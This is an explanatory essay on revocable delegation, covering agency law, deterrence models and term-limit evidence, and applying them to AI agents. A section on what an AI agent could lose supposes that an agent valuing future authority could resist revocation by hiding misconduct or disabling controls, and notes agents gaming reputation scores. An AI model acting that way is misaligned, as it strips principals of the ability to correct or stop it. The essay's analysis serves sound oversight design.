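# Revocable delegation: controlling agents by withdrawing or narrowing their authority

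## What is delegated authority, and what does revoking it change?

In revocable delegation, one party lets another act on its behalf and keeps the right to take that authority back. A company can dismiss a buyer it has appointed, a client can withdraw a lawyer's instructions, and in some places voters can recall an official before the next election. Similarly, someone who gives a calendar app access to an account can later withdraw that access. Since the mid-2020s, people have also begun to hand bookings, payments and purchases to AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and carry out actions as well as writing text. Anyone who delegates work gives up some control, and the right to revoke the authority is one way to recover some of it.

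The principal is the person or body that grants authority, and the agent is the person, body or program that acts on the principal's behalf. Authority covers everything the agent may do for the principal, and a permission is one piece of it. Revocation ends a grant of authority before it would have ended on its own.

Suppose a manufacturer hires a purchasing agent who may place supplier orders of up to $10,000 each and appoint a deputy to do some of the ordering. Later, the manufacturer gives the job to an AI agent with the same two permissions. The manufacturer is the principal in both cases, and the two grants of authority are identical on paper, but they differ considerably in practice when the manufacturer wants to revoke them.

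### The legal idea of agency

Lawyers have defined this relationship most exactly. The usual reference in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarizes judge-made law and which courts rely on heavily. Under its definition, agency arises when the principal shows that it agrees to have the agent act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is also fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty. For example, the purchasing agent may not take a commission from a supplier for sending it business, even if the supplier's prices are fair, unless the manufacturer knows and consents.

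A principal must have the right to control the agent, but need not supervise it constantly. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, covers anyone subject to another's "control or right to control", so a manufacturer that never looks at a single order is still a principal. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) illustrates the need for this right with *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 US Supreme Court case. The sponsors of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in court as agents of the state after elected officials had declined to do so. The Court refused, holding that the sponsors "answer to no one" and that people who decide for themselves what to argue, with nobody entitled to instruct them, have no principal.

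The power to revoke is part of this right of control. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes a principal who can give the agent new instructions and can end the agent's authority, even if ending it breaches a contract. Under the Missouri case *Chamberlain v. Grisham* (1950), an agent cannot insist on continuing to act once the principal has withdrawn its confidence, but the principal still faces the consequences of breaching a valid contract. So if the manufacturer promised its buyer two years and dismisses her after six months, she may have a claim for money, but she has no right to keep placing orders. There are exceptions, chiefly for powers given as security for a debt.

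The legal account of agency does not fit an AI agent neatly. In *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott and Tan (2025) warn that the legal definition does not necessarily cover the "instrumentalities" that other fields call agents. The *Restatement* definition is about persons, who can consent and owe loyalty. Economists use the word more loosely, for almost any case in which one party engages another to perform a service and lets it make some of the decisions. Engineers have borrowed from both. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from the legal notion of delegation and turns it into rules that an access-control program can check.

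People can give a program authority, limit it and take it back, as they can with a human agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability, which are harder to assign to a program. A human buyer who betrays the person she buys for can lose her savings in a lawsuit, but a program has no savings, so any such loss falls on the people who built it, supplied it or set it to work.

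### Authority and ability

Suppose a supplier's website would accept a $40,000 order from the purchasing agent's login, although she has no authority to place it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has a duty to stay within her authority, but that duty does not stop the order from going through. She also still has the authority to order when the website is down, even though she can't use it.

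A duty to stay within a limit is often enough to restrain a person, who understands the limit and has a job and a reputation to lose. The gap between authority and ability matters more for AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a flight booking. A user could paste credit card details into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it into doing otherwise. Or the user could authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card and rejects any purchase above a set amount. This puts the same limit on the agent's authority, but also limits its ability to overspend.

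*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule: written restrictions work only when an organisation's procedures and technical controls enforce them. The enforcing usually falls to someone other than the principal. In the division of labour that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes, records of delegation show what an AI agent may do, and the services it uses hold it to those limits. (Economists draw a neighbouring distinction. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which can drift to a subordinate whose proposals the boss always signs.)

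Revocation directly changes only the agent's authority. In law, it takes effect when the agent has notice of it, because an agent has authority only while she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. A manufacturer's buyer who is dismissed by letter therefore keeps her authority until she reads the letter. After that, she remains able to buy until somebody cancels the company card and disables her login. A supplier who has not heard about the dismissal may still be able to hold the manufacturer to an order she places.

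On 18 February 2025, a Washington software company that served more than 45 federal agencies fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting. According to the US Justice Department's May 2026 press release, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the brothers immediately set about harming the company and its customers, and deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours. ACS, the Australian computing society, gives the time as 56 minutes and reported that the company had cut off Sohaib's account during the call but left Muneeb's working. On either timing, both men had lost their authority before the first deletion, but they could still delete the databases because one account still worked.

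Cutting off one agent also requires the agent to have its own credential, meaning a key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of permission. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of a night club that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later shut the friend out without changing it, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. The report calls this impersonation and uses "delegation" only for access that the owner can revoke separately and trace to the person using it. Similarly, a manufacturer that lets its AI agent log in with the finance director's password cannot shut the agent out without changing the director's password, and cannot tell which of them logged in.

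*Delegation Rights* (2026) sets a fuller standard for revoking the authority of AI agents that act inside a user's online accounts. Revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop automated actions still waiting to run and, where the rules provide for it, oblige the agent's operator to delete data. The user should not have to close the account. Without effective revocation, the paper argues, delegation starts to look like a transfer of the account. That seems right, because a principal who can declare an agent's authority ended but can't cut off its access has lost most of the practical control, even if the legal claim remains.

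### Taking back all of it, some of it, or all of it for a while

Full revocation is the bluntest of several ways to limit an agent's authority. Narrowing removes only part of that authority. Suspension withholds it temporarily while the principal settles a question, and expiry ends it at a set time or event without a further decision. The following examples apply these measures to the purchasing agent.

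| Measure | What the agent may do afterwards | How full authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| Full revocation | Place no orders and appoint no deputy | The manufacturer makes a new grant |
| Cut to 1,000 dollars | Place orders up to 1,000 dollars each; still appoint a deputy | The manufacturer raises the limit |
| Suspension during an audit | Place no orders and appoint no deputy until the audit ends | The manufacturer lifts the suspension |
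| Expiry on 31 December | Everything until that date, nothing after it | The manufacturer renews the grant |

The cut to 1,000 dollars limits the size of each order but not the number of orders, so an agent could still spend 10,000 dollars by placing ten. A manufacturer worried about the total needs a monthly cap as well. A principal can also narrow other parts of an agent's authority. *Overlaying Governance* lists grants that hold only under a stated condition, such as a region, and grants that an agent may pass on only a fixed number of times. The manufacturer could confine its agent to European suppliers, or withdraw the agent's right to appoint a deputy and leave the spending limit unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues propose adjusting such limits continuously, with caps on transaction value for AI agents that have earned little trust and more freedom for those with a good record.

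Suspension suits a principal who has a suspicion but no proof. While it lasts, it halts the ordering as completely as revocation does, and it commits the manufacturer to less. But a factory without a buyer still runs short of parts, and a suspension that nobody reviews in effect becomes a revocation.

When a grant of authority has an end date, the agent's authority lapses unless the principal renews it, instead of continuing until the principal revokes it. Expiry is easy to combine with revocation. In the scheme described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), each delegation to an AI agent lapses after a fixed interval, and a separate mechanism lets the owner revoke it sooner if the AI agent misbehaves. The law also has a form of expiry, though a less precise one. An agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer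 want the act done. For example, a buyer who learns that a factory has burned down should stop ordering parts for it without being told.

Principals can also intervene without changing the grant of authority. A veto blocks one act. If the manufacturer refuses an 8,000-dollar order for desks, the buyer may still place another 8,000-dollar order the same afternoon. Punishment penalizes the agent for something she has already done. The manufacturer can withhold the buyer's bonus or sue her while she keeps her authority. Revocation and punishment are easy to confuse because dismissal often does both, but a manufacturer can revoke authority without blaming anyone, for instance because it has decided to make the parts itself.

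Shutting down an AI agent stops the program but doesn't necessarily change its permissions. If its credential stays valid, a restarted copy can go on placing orders, and so can anyone who has stolen the credential. Revoking the agent's permission to place orders leaves the program running, and it can still do whatever its other permissions allow, including sending emails to suppliers. A manufacturer that suspects its AI agent of serious misbehaviour therefore has reason to do both.

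### How revocation controls an agent

Revocation can control an agent in three ways. The simplest is by stopping further acts. Once the manufacturer has closed the buyer's accounts and told the suppliers, she can't place more orders in its name, whether or not she agrees. This works only if the revocation is enforced or the agent complies, and it doesn't affect orders she has already placed.

The possibility of revocation can also deter misconduct. A buyer may turn down a supplier's gift because she expects to lose her job if the manufacturer finds out. This works only if the agent foresees the loss and cares about it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents meet this condition, and question whether one would care about being fired. They add that a company whose AI agents are often fired will try to make them behave better, so the threat can influence the supplier instead of the program,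 but they say such efforts have had only modest success so far.

The third way is replacement. Removing a bad agent lets the principal appoint a better one, which can help even if the threat of removal never changed anyone's conduct. The gain depends on who is available. A manufacturer that dismisses a careless buyer and hires another from the same pool, with no better way of telling careful buyers from careless ones, may go through a search and get the same results. Replacing an AI agent with another copy of the same model, given the same instructions, is even less likely to help.

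These effects can occur separately. A buyer in her last week before retirement has little to fear from dismissal, but closing her account still stops her from placing orders. An AI agent may be easy to replace even if the threat of losing its permissions doesn't change its behavior. Cutting the limit to 1,000 dollars stops the large orders and may serve as a warning, but it leaves the same agent in the job.

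How much control the manufacturer has depends on what triggers revocation, who holds the power to revoke and what the principal can see. The trigger might be a single order over the limit, a year of poor prices or a set date, and an agent who knows the trigger can plan around it. The owner, a board that meets four times a year or the company that hosts the AI agent might hold the power, and they will act at different speeds and want different things. An owner who sees only a monthly total cannot tell whether a 9,000-dollar order went to the best supplier in the region or to the buyer's cousin, and has no reason to revoke anything until the total looks wrong.

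## Why would the threat of revocation change an agent's behaviour?

An agent has a reason to stay honest if she expects to lose more than she gains by abusing her authority. Economists and political scientists have expressed this as a formula, which shows how large a temptation the threat of revocation can outweigh and when the threat stops working.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the manufacturer's buyer earns $10,000 a year more in her job than she could anywhere else. This amount, w, is the value of her authority per period. A supplier offers her a secret commission, worth g, to steer one order to it. If she accepts, the manufacturer finds out with probability q, and if it does, it dismisses her permanently. She values a dollar next year at d dollars today, where d is less than 1.

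She collects this year's pay whether or not she takes the commission, so the abuse puts only her later income at risk. Today, that income is worth

d·w + d²·w + d³·w + … = d·w/(1 − d).

With w = 10 (in thousands of dollars) and d = 0.9, the sum runs 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, and comes to 90. She loses this amount only if the manufacturer finds out, so her expected loss is q times as large. She stays honest if the commission is no bigger than that:

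g ≤ d·q·w/(1 − d).

If the manufacturer has an even chance of finding out, the threat deters the buyer from taking any commission up to $45,000. If the chance is one in twenty, that limit drops to $4,500, and if the manufacturer has no chance of finding out, the threat has no effect. The limits are the same for a buyer who plans to take a commission every year.

Suppose the manufacturer also dismisses honest buyers by mistake, with probability f = 0.05 each year, while a dishonest buyer's total risk of dismissal stays at 0.5. The value of the buyer's future income falls from 90 to about 62, because she may now lose the job even if she is honest. Taking the commission also adds only 0.45 to her risk of dismissal, because she already faces a risk of 0.05. The largest gain that the threat can deter is now d·(q − f)·w/(1 − d·(1 − f)), or about 28.

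| Chance that a dishonest buyer loses the job | Chance that an honest buyer loses it | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $45,000 |
| 0.05 | 0 | $4,500 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | about $28,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | nothing |

In the last row, the manufacturer dismisses as many honest buyers as dishonest ones, so honesty doesn't protect her job at all.

### Dismissal and re-election

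The condition is a simplified version of one in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), which uses it to explain why unemployment persists. Employers can't watch everyone all the time, so they rely on the threat of dismissal to stop workers from shirking. The threat works only if the job is better than whatever the worker can get next. Firms therefore pay more than the going wage. When they all do so, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment deters shirking because a dismissed worker can't walk straight into an equally good job.

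In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a worker puts in the effort if the chance of being caught shirking, multiplied by the difference in lifetime value between having the job and being unemployed, is at least as large as the effort she would save by shirking. So w is the difference in value between the job and the alternative, and depends on more than the salary. If another firm offers the buyer a job that pays only $3,000 a year less, an even chance of detection can deter a commission of at most $13,500, down from $45,000. The model also includes workers who lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as relocation. This weakens the threat much as wrongful dismissal does, because a worker who expects to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm".

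In their model, firms dismiss shirkers rather than cut their pay, because a worker on lower pay has less to lose and would shirk again. Similarly, a buyer whose authority is narrowed may care less about keeping the rest. But narrowing can also reduce what she can take. If the manufacturer limits her to $1,000 an order, a supplier has little reason to pay her a large commission on any one order.

Ferejohn (1986) applied similar reasoning to elections in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Voters in his model see results but not effort, and they re-elect any politician whose results reach a set standard. The politician learns how favourable conditions are before deciding how hard to work. He can meet a low standard with little effort, but if the standard is too high, he gives up whenever conditions are poor because he will lose office anyway. Politicians work harder when office is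 worth more, and less hard when they have a good chance of returning after a defeat, as in a system where two parties alternate.

Ferejohn concluded that voters should keep the same standard from term to term. Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a flaw in this part of the analysis in a comment that shares the title of Ferejohn's paper, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Voters do better if they grow more lenient over time. This gets more effort out of the politician early on, probably because the prospect of easier terms later makes it more valuable to survive the current one.

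Voters can also lose this control by disagreeing. If each voter in Ferejohn's model looks only at his own share of the benefits, the politician needs to satisfy only the majority that demands the least. Voters then lower their demands to be part of that majority, until he doesn't have to give them anything. They regain control if they all judge him by overall results. A buyer who serves several departments could play them off against one another in the same way.

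### Where the threat fails

A buyer who retires on 31 December has no later income from the job to lose, so the threat of dismissal can't deter her in her final year. If she knows her retirement date in advance, the threat weakens well before that year. With an even chance of detection, it deters her from stealing up to about $18,000 when she has five more years to go, but only $4,500 when she has one. These figures ignore anything she might steal later.

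The problem can also spread to earlier terms. As Ferejohn explains, voters who expect an official to misbehave in his last term have no reason to elect him to it. The official then has nothing to lose in the term before, so voters should not elect him to that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that the game never ends. He suggests thinking of the competitors as political parties, which outlast their politicians and can discipline them.

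The economists Becker and Stigler proposed that officials lose a pension if they misbehave. A pension gives the retiring buyer something to lose in her final year. But Shapiro and Stiglitz point out a problem with performance bonds, which are deposits that a worker forfeits for shirking. An employer who keeps the forfeited money has an incentive to make false accusations. A manufacturer has the same incentive to accuse its buyer falsely if doing so saves it the pension.

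Expiry also creates a last period. If the buyer's authority ends on a fixed date whatever she does, the manufacturer is protected if it forgets to revoke it, but she has less reason to behave well as the date approaches. The manufacturer can restore some of the threat by making renewal depend on her record. Once a principal has revoked all of an agent's authority, it can no longer deter the agent by threatening to do so. The Akhter brothers had no jobs left to lose when they deleted government databases after their employer fired them.

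Deterrence also fails when the agent gains nothing from keeping her authority. If the buyer dislikes the job and has an equally good offer elsewhere, w is zero, and better detection won't help because the probability of detection is multiplied by w.

The threat of revocation may also not work when a single gain is larger than what the agent would lose. Even if the manufacturer were certain to catch her, the threat of losing a job worth $90,000 in future income would not deter a buyer who could send herself $500,000 and disappear. The manufacturer needs other penalties, such as prosecution, or a spending limit on each order that keeps g small enough for the threat of dismissal to deter her.

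### Punishing bad conduct or choosing better agents

A principal who removes an agent for misconduct may not be trying to deter anyone. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argued that voters may use elections more to select good types than to sanction bad conduct. A good type is a competent politician who wants roughly what the voters want, and so would serve them well without any threat of removal.

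Fearon's argument depends on what voters have reason to do on election day. The misconduct has already happened, so a voter who cares about results wants to know who will govern better from now on. If all politicians are alike, voters lose nothing by removing an incumbent who performed badly, so the threat to do so is believable. But if politicians differ even slightly, a voter who removes a good one to punish one poor result ends up with a worse one. Fearon also noted that many voters support term limits and distrust politicians who are too eager for re-election, which would be odd if they were relying on the desire for re-election to keep politicians honest.

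Sanctioning and selection can also interfere with each other. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses a model in which some politicians are honest and others are corrupt, and the corrupt ones may behave well in their first term to win a second. Suppose half of all politicians are honest, and a corrupt one behaves well 60% of the time. A voter who sees a good first term can then be 62.5% confident that the politician is honest. If the threat of losing office were strong enough to make every corrupt politician behave, the voter's confidence would fall to 50%, because everyone would have the same record. So a manufacturer that has watched its buyer closely for five years may know that she responds to being watched, but not how she would act if it stopped watching.

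We can better separate the two effects by studying agents who keep their authority but can't win more of it by behaving well. Term limits create such agents, but they also interfere with selection. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago points out that a term limit excludes the incumbent who won the last election, who is probably better than the average candidate if voters chose well.

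### Evidence from term limits

The most direct evidence comes from Brazil. A constitutional amendment in 1997 allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term, and in 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports from 476 municipalities to estimate how much of the audited federal money was tied to corruption, which they defined as rigged procurement, diversion of funds or inflated prices. They compared 270 first-term mayors, who could run again, with 206 second-term mayors, who could not.

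Corruption affected 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan describe this as a 27% reduction, worth about US$55,000 per municipality. The gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when they adjusted for differences between mayors and between towns. An early draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), reported that mayors in their final term misappropriated 57% more, whereas the published averages imply about a third more.

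Mayors' eligibility to run again wasn't assigned by lottery, as the audits were, so the gap might have other causes. For example, towns that re-elect their mayors might tolerate more corruption. To test this, Ferraz and Finan compared mayors who had narrowly won re-election in 2000 with those who had narrowly lost, since the two groups of towns should be similar. Estimates of the gap ranged from 2.8 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, although the most flexible model was too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

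Second-term mayors have also won more elections, so they may be better at both politics and stealing. When Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who went on to win in 2004, the gap was 4 points. This comparison favours the first-term group, because the published audits had helped voters remove some of the corrupt mayors from it. When they instead used first-term mayors who were predicted to win by a statistical model based on towns without an audit, the gap was 3.4 points.

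Experience is harder to rule out as an explanation, because mayors may learn to steal over time. The gap was 3.8 points when second-term mayors were compared with first-term mayors who had held the office in an earlier period. It was 2.7 points, and not statistically significant, when the comparison group also included former local legislators. Ferraz and Finan accept that they can't reject learning entirely, but the kinds of misconduct involved provide better evidence against it. The auditors also recorded mismanagement that voters seldom notice, such as badly stored medicine or contracts with too few bidders, and first- and second-term mayors did not differ significantly on this measure. If second-term mayors had simply become better at breaking rules, they should have broken more of these too. First-term mayors also won more federal grants as the election approached, as one would expect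 from people trying to keep their jobs.

Politicians may also slacken with time even if they can keep running. *Optimal Political Career Dynamics* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2021) presents a model in which a good record makes re-election safer and effort tends to decline with time in office. A second-term mayor might therefore have become somewhat less careful even without a term limit, in which case part of the Brazilian gap reflects tenure rather than the term limit. But if voters had already removed some of the worst mayors in 2000, this selection would make the second-term group look cleaner, and the gap would understate the effect of the threat.

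The gap disappeared where the mayor's own party held about 55% of the local council, which fits the theory, since a mayor who is almost sure to win has little to fear. Less intuitively, the gap was only 1.4 points in towns with a radio station or newspaper, compared with almost 10 points in towns without either. The paper's conclusion describes this pattern the other way round. Only about 80 of the towns had no local media, so the larger figure is based on a small group.

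According to the deterrence condition, better information should strengthen the threat. But Ferraz and Finan argue that local media may reveal what kind of person the mayor is, not only what he has done. If voters will learn that a mayor is corrupt however he behaves, he can't keep his office by behaving well, so he steals in his first term and voters then remove him. They add that the prediction reverses if voters learn about his actions instead. Deterrence therefore requires information that depends on the agent's conduct, because an agent who expects to lose her authority whatever she does has no reason to behave well.

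Ferraz and Finan also cite research in which term limits changed the fiscal and environmental policies of US governors, though the evidence from state legislatures is more mixed. The Brazilian study is good evidence that the threat of losing office reduces corruption. But the reduction was moderate, and there was still a good deal of corruption under mayors who could run again.

### What could an AI agent lose?

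An AI agent has no salary to lose, and it isn't obvious what w would be. The threat may work on the company that supplies the agent, as Bucci and colleagues suggested. In that case, w is the customer's future business, and the company can respond by retraining the model. Whether the threat can also work on the agent is more controversial.

One view is that deterrence requires goals that extend beyond the current task. If an AI agent aims only to place this week's order, it needs its permission until the order goes through, so the threat of revocation may influence it until then. After that, it loses nothing if the manufacturer revokes the permission, and the same is true at the end of every task. The threat would carry over from one task to the next only if the agent wanted something in later weeks that its authority would help it get.

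Such goals would also give the agent a reason to resist revocation, a problem formally modelled in the off-switch game. An agent that values its future authority can protect it by behaving well, but also by hiding misconduct or disabling the controls. Even an honest agent has a reason to resist. In the example with wrongful revocation, its authority is worth about 69, counting the current year, but would be worth 100 if nobody could ever revoke it, so the agent would gain about 31 by making revocation impossible. A human buyer has the same incentive, but she usually can't edit the systems that hold her permissions.

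The other view is that training can instead dispose a model to stay within its permissions. Developers can penalise it in training whenever it exceeds them, until it keeps to them by habit. It then needs no stake in the future, just as many honest buyers would refuse a commission without working out the odds of detection. Even with nothing to lose, it might also respond to a warning about revocation because it has learned how people react to such warnings. Such a model is closer to Fearon's good type than to a deterred bad one. But developers can penalise only the misconduct they notice. If they miss some of it, the model may learn to respect its limits only in situations where they were able to catch it.

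A comparison like the Brazilian one could help tell these cases apart. A tester could give an AI agent the same temptation twice, telling it once that its permissions will end after the task whatever it does, and once that renewal depends on its conduct. If the threat restrains the agent, it should behave worse in the first trial. If training has given it a reliable habit of staying within its permissions, the difference should be small. The manufacturer would then have little to gain from threatening the agent, but also less reason to fear that the agent would resist losing its authority.

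## What should trigger revocation?

A manufacturer might end its buyer's authority because an audit caught her stealing, because her average price rose above a limit, or because it prefers someone else. These grounds differ in how much the manufacturer must know before it acts and in the mistakes it is likely to make.

| Trigger | What the principal needs to know | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
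| The principal's discretion | Only what it wants | Removes good agents on a whim or a rumour |
| Proven cause | Evidence that would persuade a neutral judge | Leaves bad agents in place for lack of proof |
| A measured threshold | A number that tracks conduct | Catches unlucky agents and misses those who manage the number |
| Completion of the task | When the work is really finished | Ends access while some work remains, or long after it is done |
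| A change in circumstances | Which facts the grant depended on, and whether they still hold | Overlooks a change that nobody thought to list |
| A scheduled review | The agent's record up to that date | Approves out of habit, and misses trouble between reviews |
| Expiry | The date | Ends useful authority because nobody renewed it |

Agency law usually lets a principal revoke an agent's authority at its discretion, and *Delegation Rights* would let users do the same with AI agents. The paper also recommends that users authorise one task at a time, so that permission for one job doesn't become a general licence to act in their accounts.

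Careless use of discretion leads to wrongful dismissals, which weaken deterrence. Requiring proof protects honest buyers but also makes it harder to dismiss dishonest buyers who leave little evidence. Suppose a strict standard of proof makes an honest buyer completely safe from dismissal and lowers a dishonest buyer's yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.2. With the figures from the last section, the largest commission the threat of dismissal can deter falls from about $28,000 to $18,000. The stricter standard would strengthen the threat only if the dishonest buyer's risk stayed above about 0.31.

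A measured threshold avoids the need for proof, but the number can mislead. A rise in the price of steel could push an honest buyer over her limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent could inflate its reputation score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A human buyer whose manager counts late deliveries could similarly order everything from a nearby warehouse, regardless of price.

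Authority can also become inappropriate when the agent has done nothing wrong. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes systems that keep running after the reason for authorising them has gone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws, now fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. These five cases show that the failure happens in deployed products, but not how often.

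A principal can't watch for every change, and the most conspicuous ones may not matter. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a change deserves attention if the grant depended on what changed, however small the change was and wherever it came from. The manufacturer could move its head office without affecting the buyer's authority, but a new bank account number for one supplier may be a good reason to hold the next payment.

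### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Most evidence of misconduct falls short of proof, so the manufacturer has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the buyer is dishonest, B the loss from stopping an honest buyer and H the harm from leaving a dishonest one in place. If the manufacturer keeps her, its expected loss is p·H. If it revokes her authority, its expected loss is (1 − p)·B. Revocation is the better choice when

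p·H > (1 − p)·B, or equivalently p > B/(B + H).

Suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 is bad, and that an alarm flags 90% of bad agents and 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 agents, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged agents, or about 8%, are bad. The alarm is fairly accurate, but most of the agents it flags are good because good agents far outnumber bad ones.

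If H is 99 times B, revocation is right whenever the probability of misconduct exceeds 1%, so the manufacturer should revoke after an alarm. If H is only 9 times B, the probability must exceed 10%, so the manufacturer should not revoke. The two choices are equally good when H is about 11 times B. The result also depends on how common bad agents are, which a principal may not know. If 1 agent in 100 were bad, the probability of misconduct after an alarm would be 48%, and revocation would be right in both cases.

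An 8% chance that a buyer is dishonest may not justify dismissing her. Suppose that dismissing an honest buyer costs the manufacturer $10,000 and keeping a dishonest one costs $90,000. After an alarm, its expected loss is about $7,400 if it does nothing and $9,200 if it dismisses her. Suspending her for a week to audit her orders costs $1,000 whether or not she is honest. Even if the audit is no more accurate than the alarm, the expected loss is about $1,800, including the audit and its mistakes. This assumes that the audit and the alarm make mistakes independently. Running the same software on the same orders again would provide no new information.

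The rule also applies to narrowing, which prevents less harm than revocation but causes less inconvenience. Suppose cutting the buyer's limit to $1,000 per order would prevent $81,000 of the harm if she were dishonest and cause $2,000 of inconvenience if she were honest. The cut is worthwhile once the probability of dishonesty exceeds 2,000/83,000, or about 2.4%. An alarm can therefore justify narrowing her authority even when it doesn't justify revoking it.

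The rule ignores the cost of finding a replacement and the chance that the replacement will be dishonest too. It also ignores deterrence. A manufacturer that never acts on an 8% suspicion may be right each time, but its buyers will learn that alarms have no consequences. Suspending a buyer and auditing her orders also helps with deterrence, because buyers know that an alarm will lead to an audit.

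### Taking back the lead in a trauma unit

Senior doctors in one American trauma unit routinely took authority back from junior colleagues and returned it within minutes. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the unit's teams, which stabilise victims of car crashes, shootings and falls. They disguise the hospital's name, but Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where Klein taught, identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. Each team has three possible leaders: an attending surgeon, who is the most senior; a fellow in an extra year of training; and a resident who may have arrived only days earlier. Only one leads at a time, and a senior doctor can take over from a junior one at any moment.

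The researchers interviewed 33 members of the unit and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. After the first ten interviews, they wrote a tentative account of how leadership worked, showed it to the other 23 and asked what they would change. In one case, an attending surgeon sat about eight feet from the bed with a soda while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon came over, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and procedures, and went back to his chair.

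Senior doctors were more likely to take the lead when the patient needed immediate treatment to survive, or when the injury was unfamiliar. They were more likely to leave a junior doctor in charge if they trusted that doctor's ability, or if they trusted themselves to repair any mistakes. One fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". In *Qualitative Study of Emergency Medicine Residents’ Perspectives of Trauma Leadership Development*, residents describe a similar arrangement, with seniors standing by to prompt them and catch what they miss.

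These judgements fit the decision rule quite well. An unfamiliar injury makes a mistake more likely, and an urgent one makes it more harmful. H is smaller when the surgeon can repair the mistake in time. Stopping a capable resident also has a downside, because residents learn by leading. Klein and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Leana's research at an insurance company, where supervisors delegated less when a decision was important and more when the claims adjuster was competent and trusted.

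Differences in personal style fit the rule less well. Staff described some senior doctors as "micromanagers" and others as laid back, so two surgeons could make different choices about the same patient and resident.

Klein and colleagues quote a leadership textbook that advises managers not to take back work they have delegated. They saw few conflicts over taking back work in the trauma unit, and suggest several reasons. Authority belonged to positions, so a resident who had to step aside had less reason to feel insulted. Residents also stayed for only a month or two, and expected to hold the senior positions one day. Experienced nurses would fetch the attending surgeon if a resident was getting something wrong, so surgeons could safely leave residents in charge more often. A company that copied the practice without these conditions might have more trouble.

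The study covers a single hospital and relies mainly on interviews, and the observers had no medical training. It also didn't compare patient outcomes under different ways of sharing the lead, so it is better evidence of how senior doctors decided than of whether they decided well. *The pace of a trauma resuscitation* suggests the risk of leaving a less experienced doctor in charge. In that study, teams led by senior surgeons announced a treatment plan six minutes sooner on average than teams led by fellows, a difference that could determine whether a patient with severe bleeding survives.

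### Sunset clauses and expiry by default

An end date on delegated authority can be useful because the principal may not notice a problem for months. Most principals are further from the work than a surgeon eight feet from the bed, who can take over as soon as something goes wrong.

Legislatures set such dates with sunset clauses, which end a law, a public body or a power unless the legislature renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, set several surveillance powers to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress later made most of them permanent, but two lapsed in March 2020 when it failed to agree on renewing them.

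An end date mainly changes what happens when nobody acts. An open-ended grant continues through neglect, delay and disagreement, and anyone who wants to end it has to gather evidence and support. Under a sunset clause, those who want the authority to continue must do this work. This can also give the principal new information, because the agent often knows more about its own record than the principal does. For example, a buyer who has to apply for renewal every December has a reason to present her figures, although she will select the ones that favour her.

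Expiry is a sensible default if forgetting to revoke authority tends to do more damage than forgetting to renew it. This is often true of access to software. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a breach in August 2025 involving Salesloft Drift, a marketing platform that connects an AI chat agent to customer databases. Attackers used digital keys that were months old to get into more than 700 organisations. If the keys had expired after a few days, the old ones would have been useless, though the attackers could still have used a recently issued one.

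The opposite mistake is to let useful authority lapse, perhaps because the owner is on holiday when it comes up for renewal. Shorter terms limit the damage from a forgotten grant but require more renewals, and a manager with 300 to approve each quarter will probably stop reading them, so the review takes up time without removing anyone's authority.

Software can automate renewal. Verik Editorial's *The Revocation Horizon* describes a design by Saurabh Deochake in which an AI agent's credential stays valid only while its issuer keeps sending renewal signals. The agent loses access if the issuer shuts down. But if the signals go out automatically, someone has to notice misconduct and stop the signals, just as someone would have to notice it and revoke an open-ended grant.

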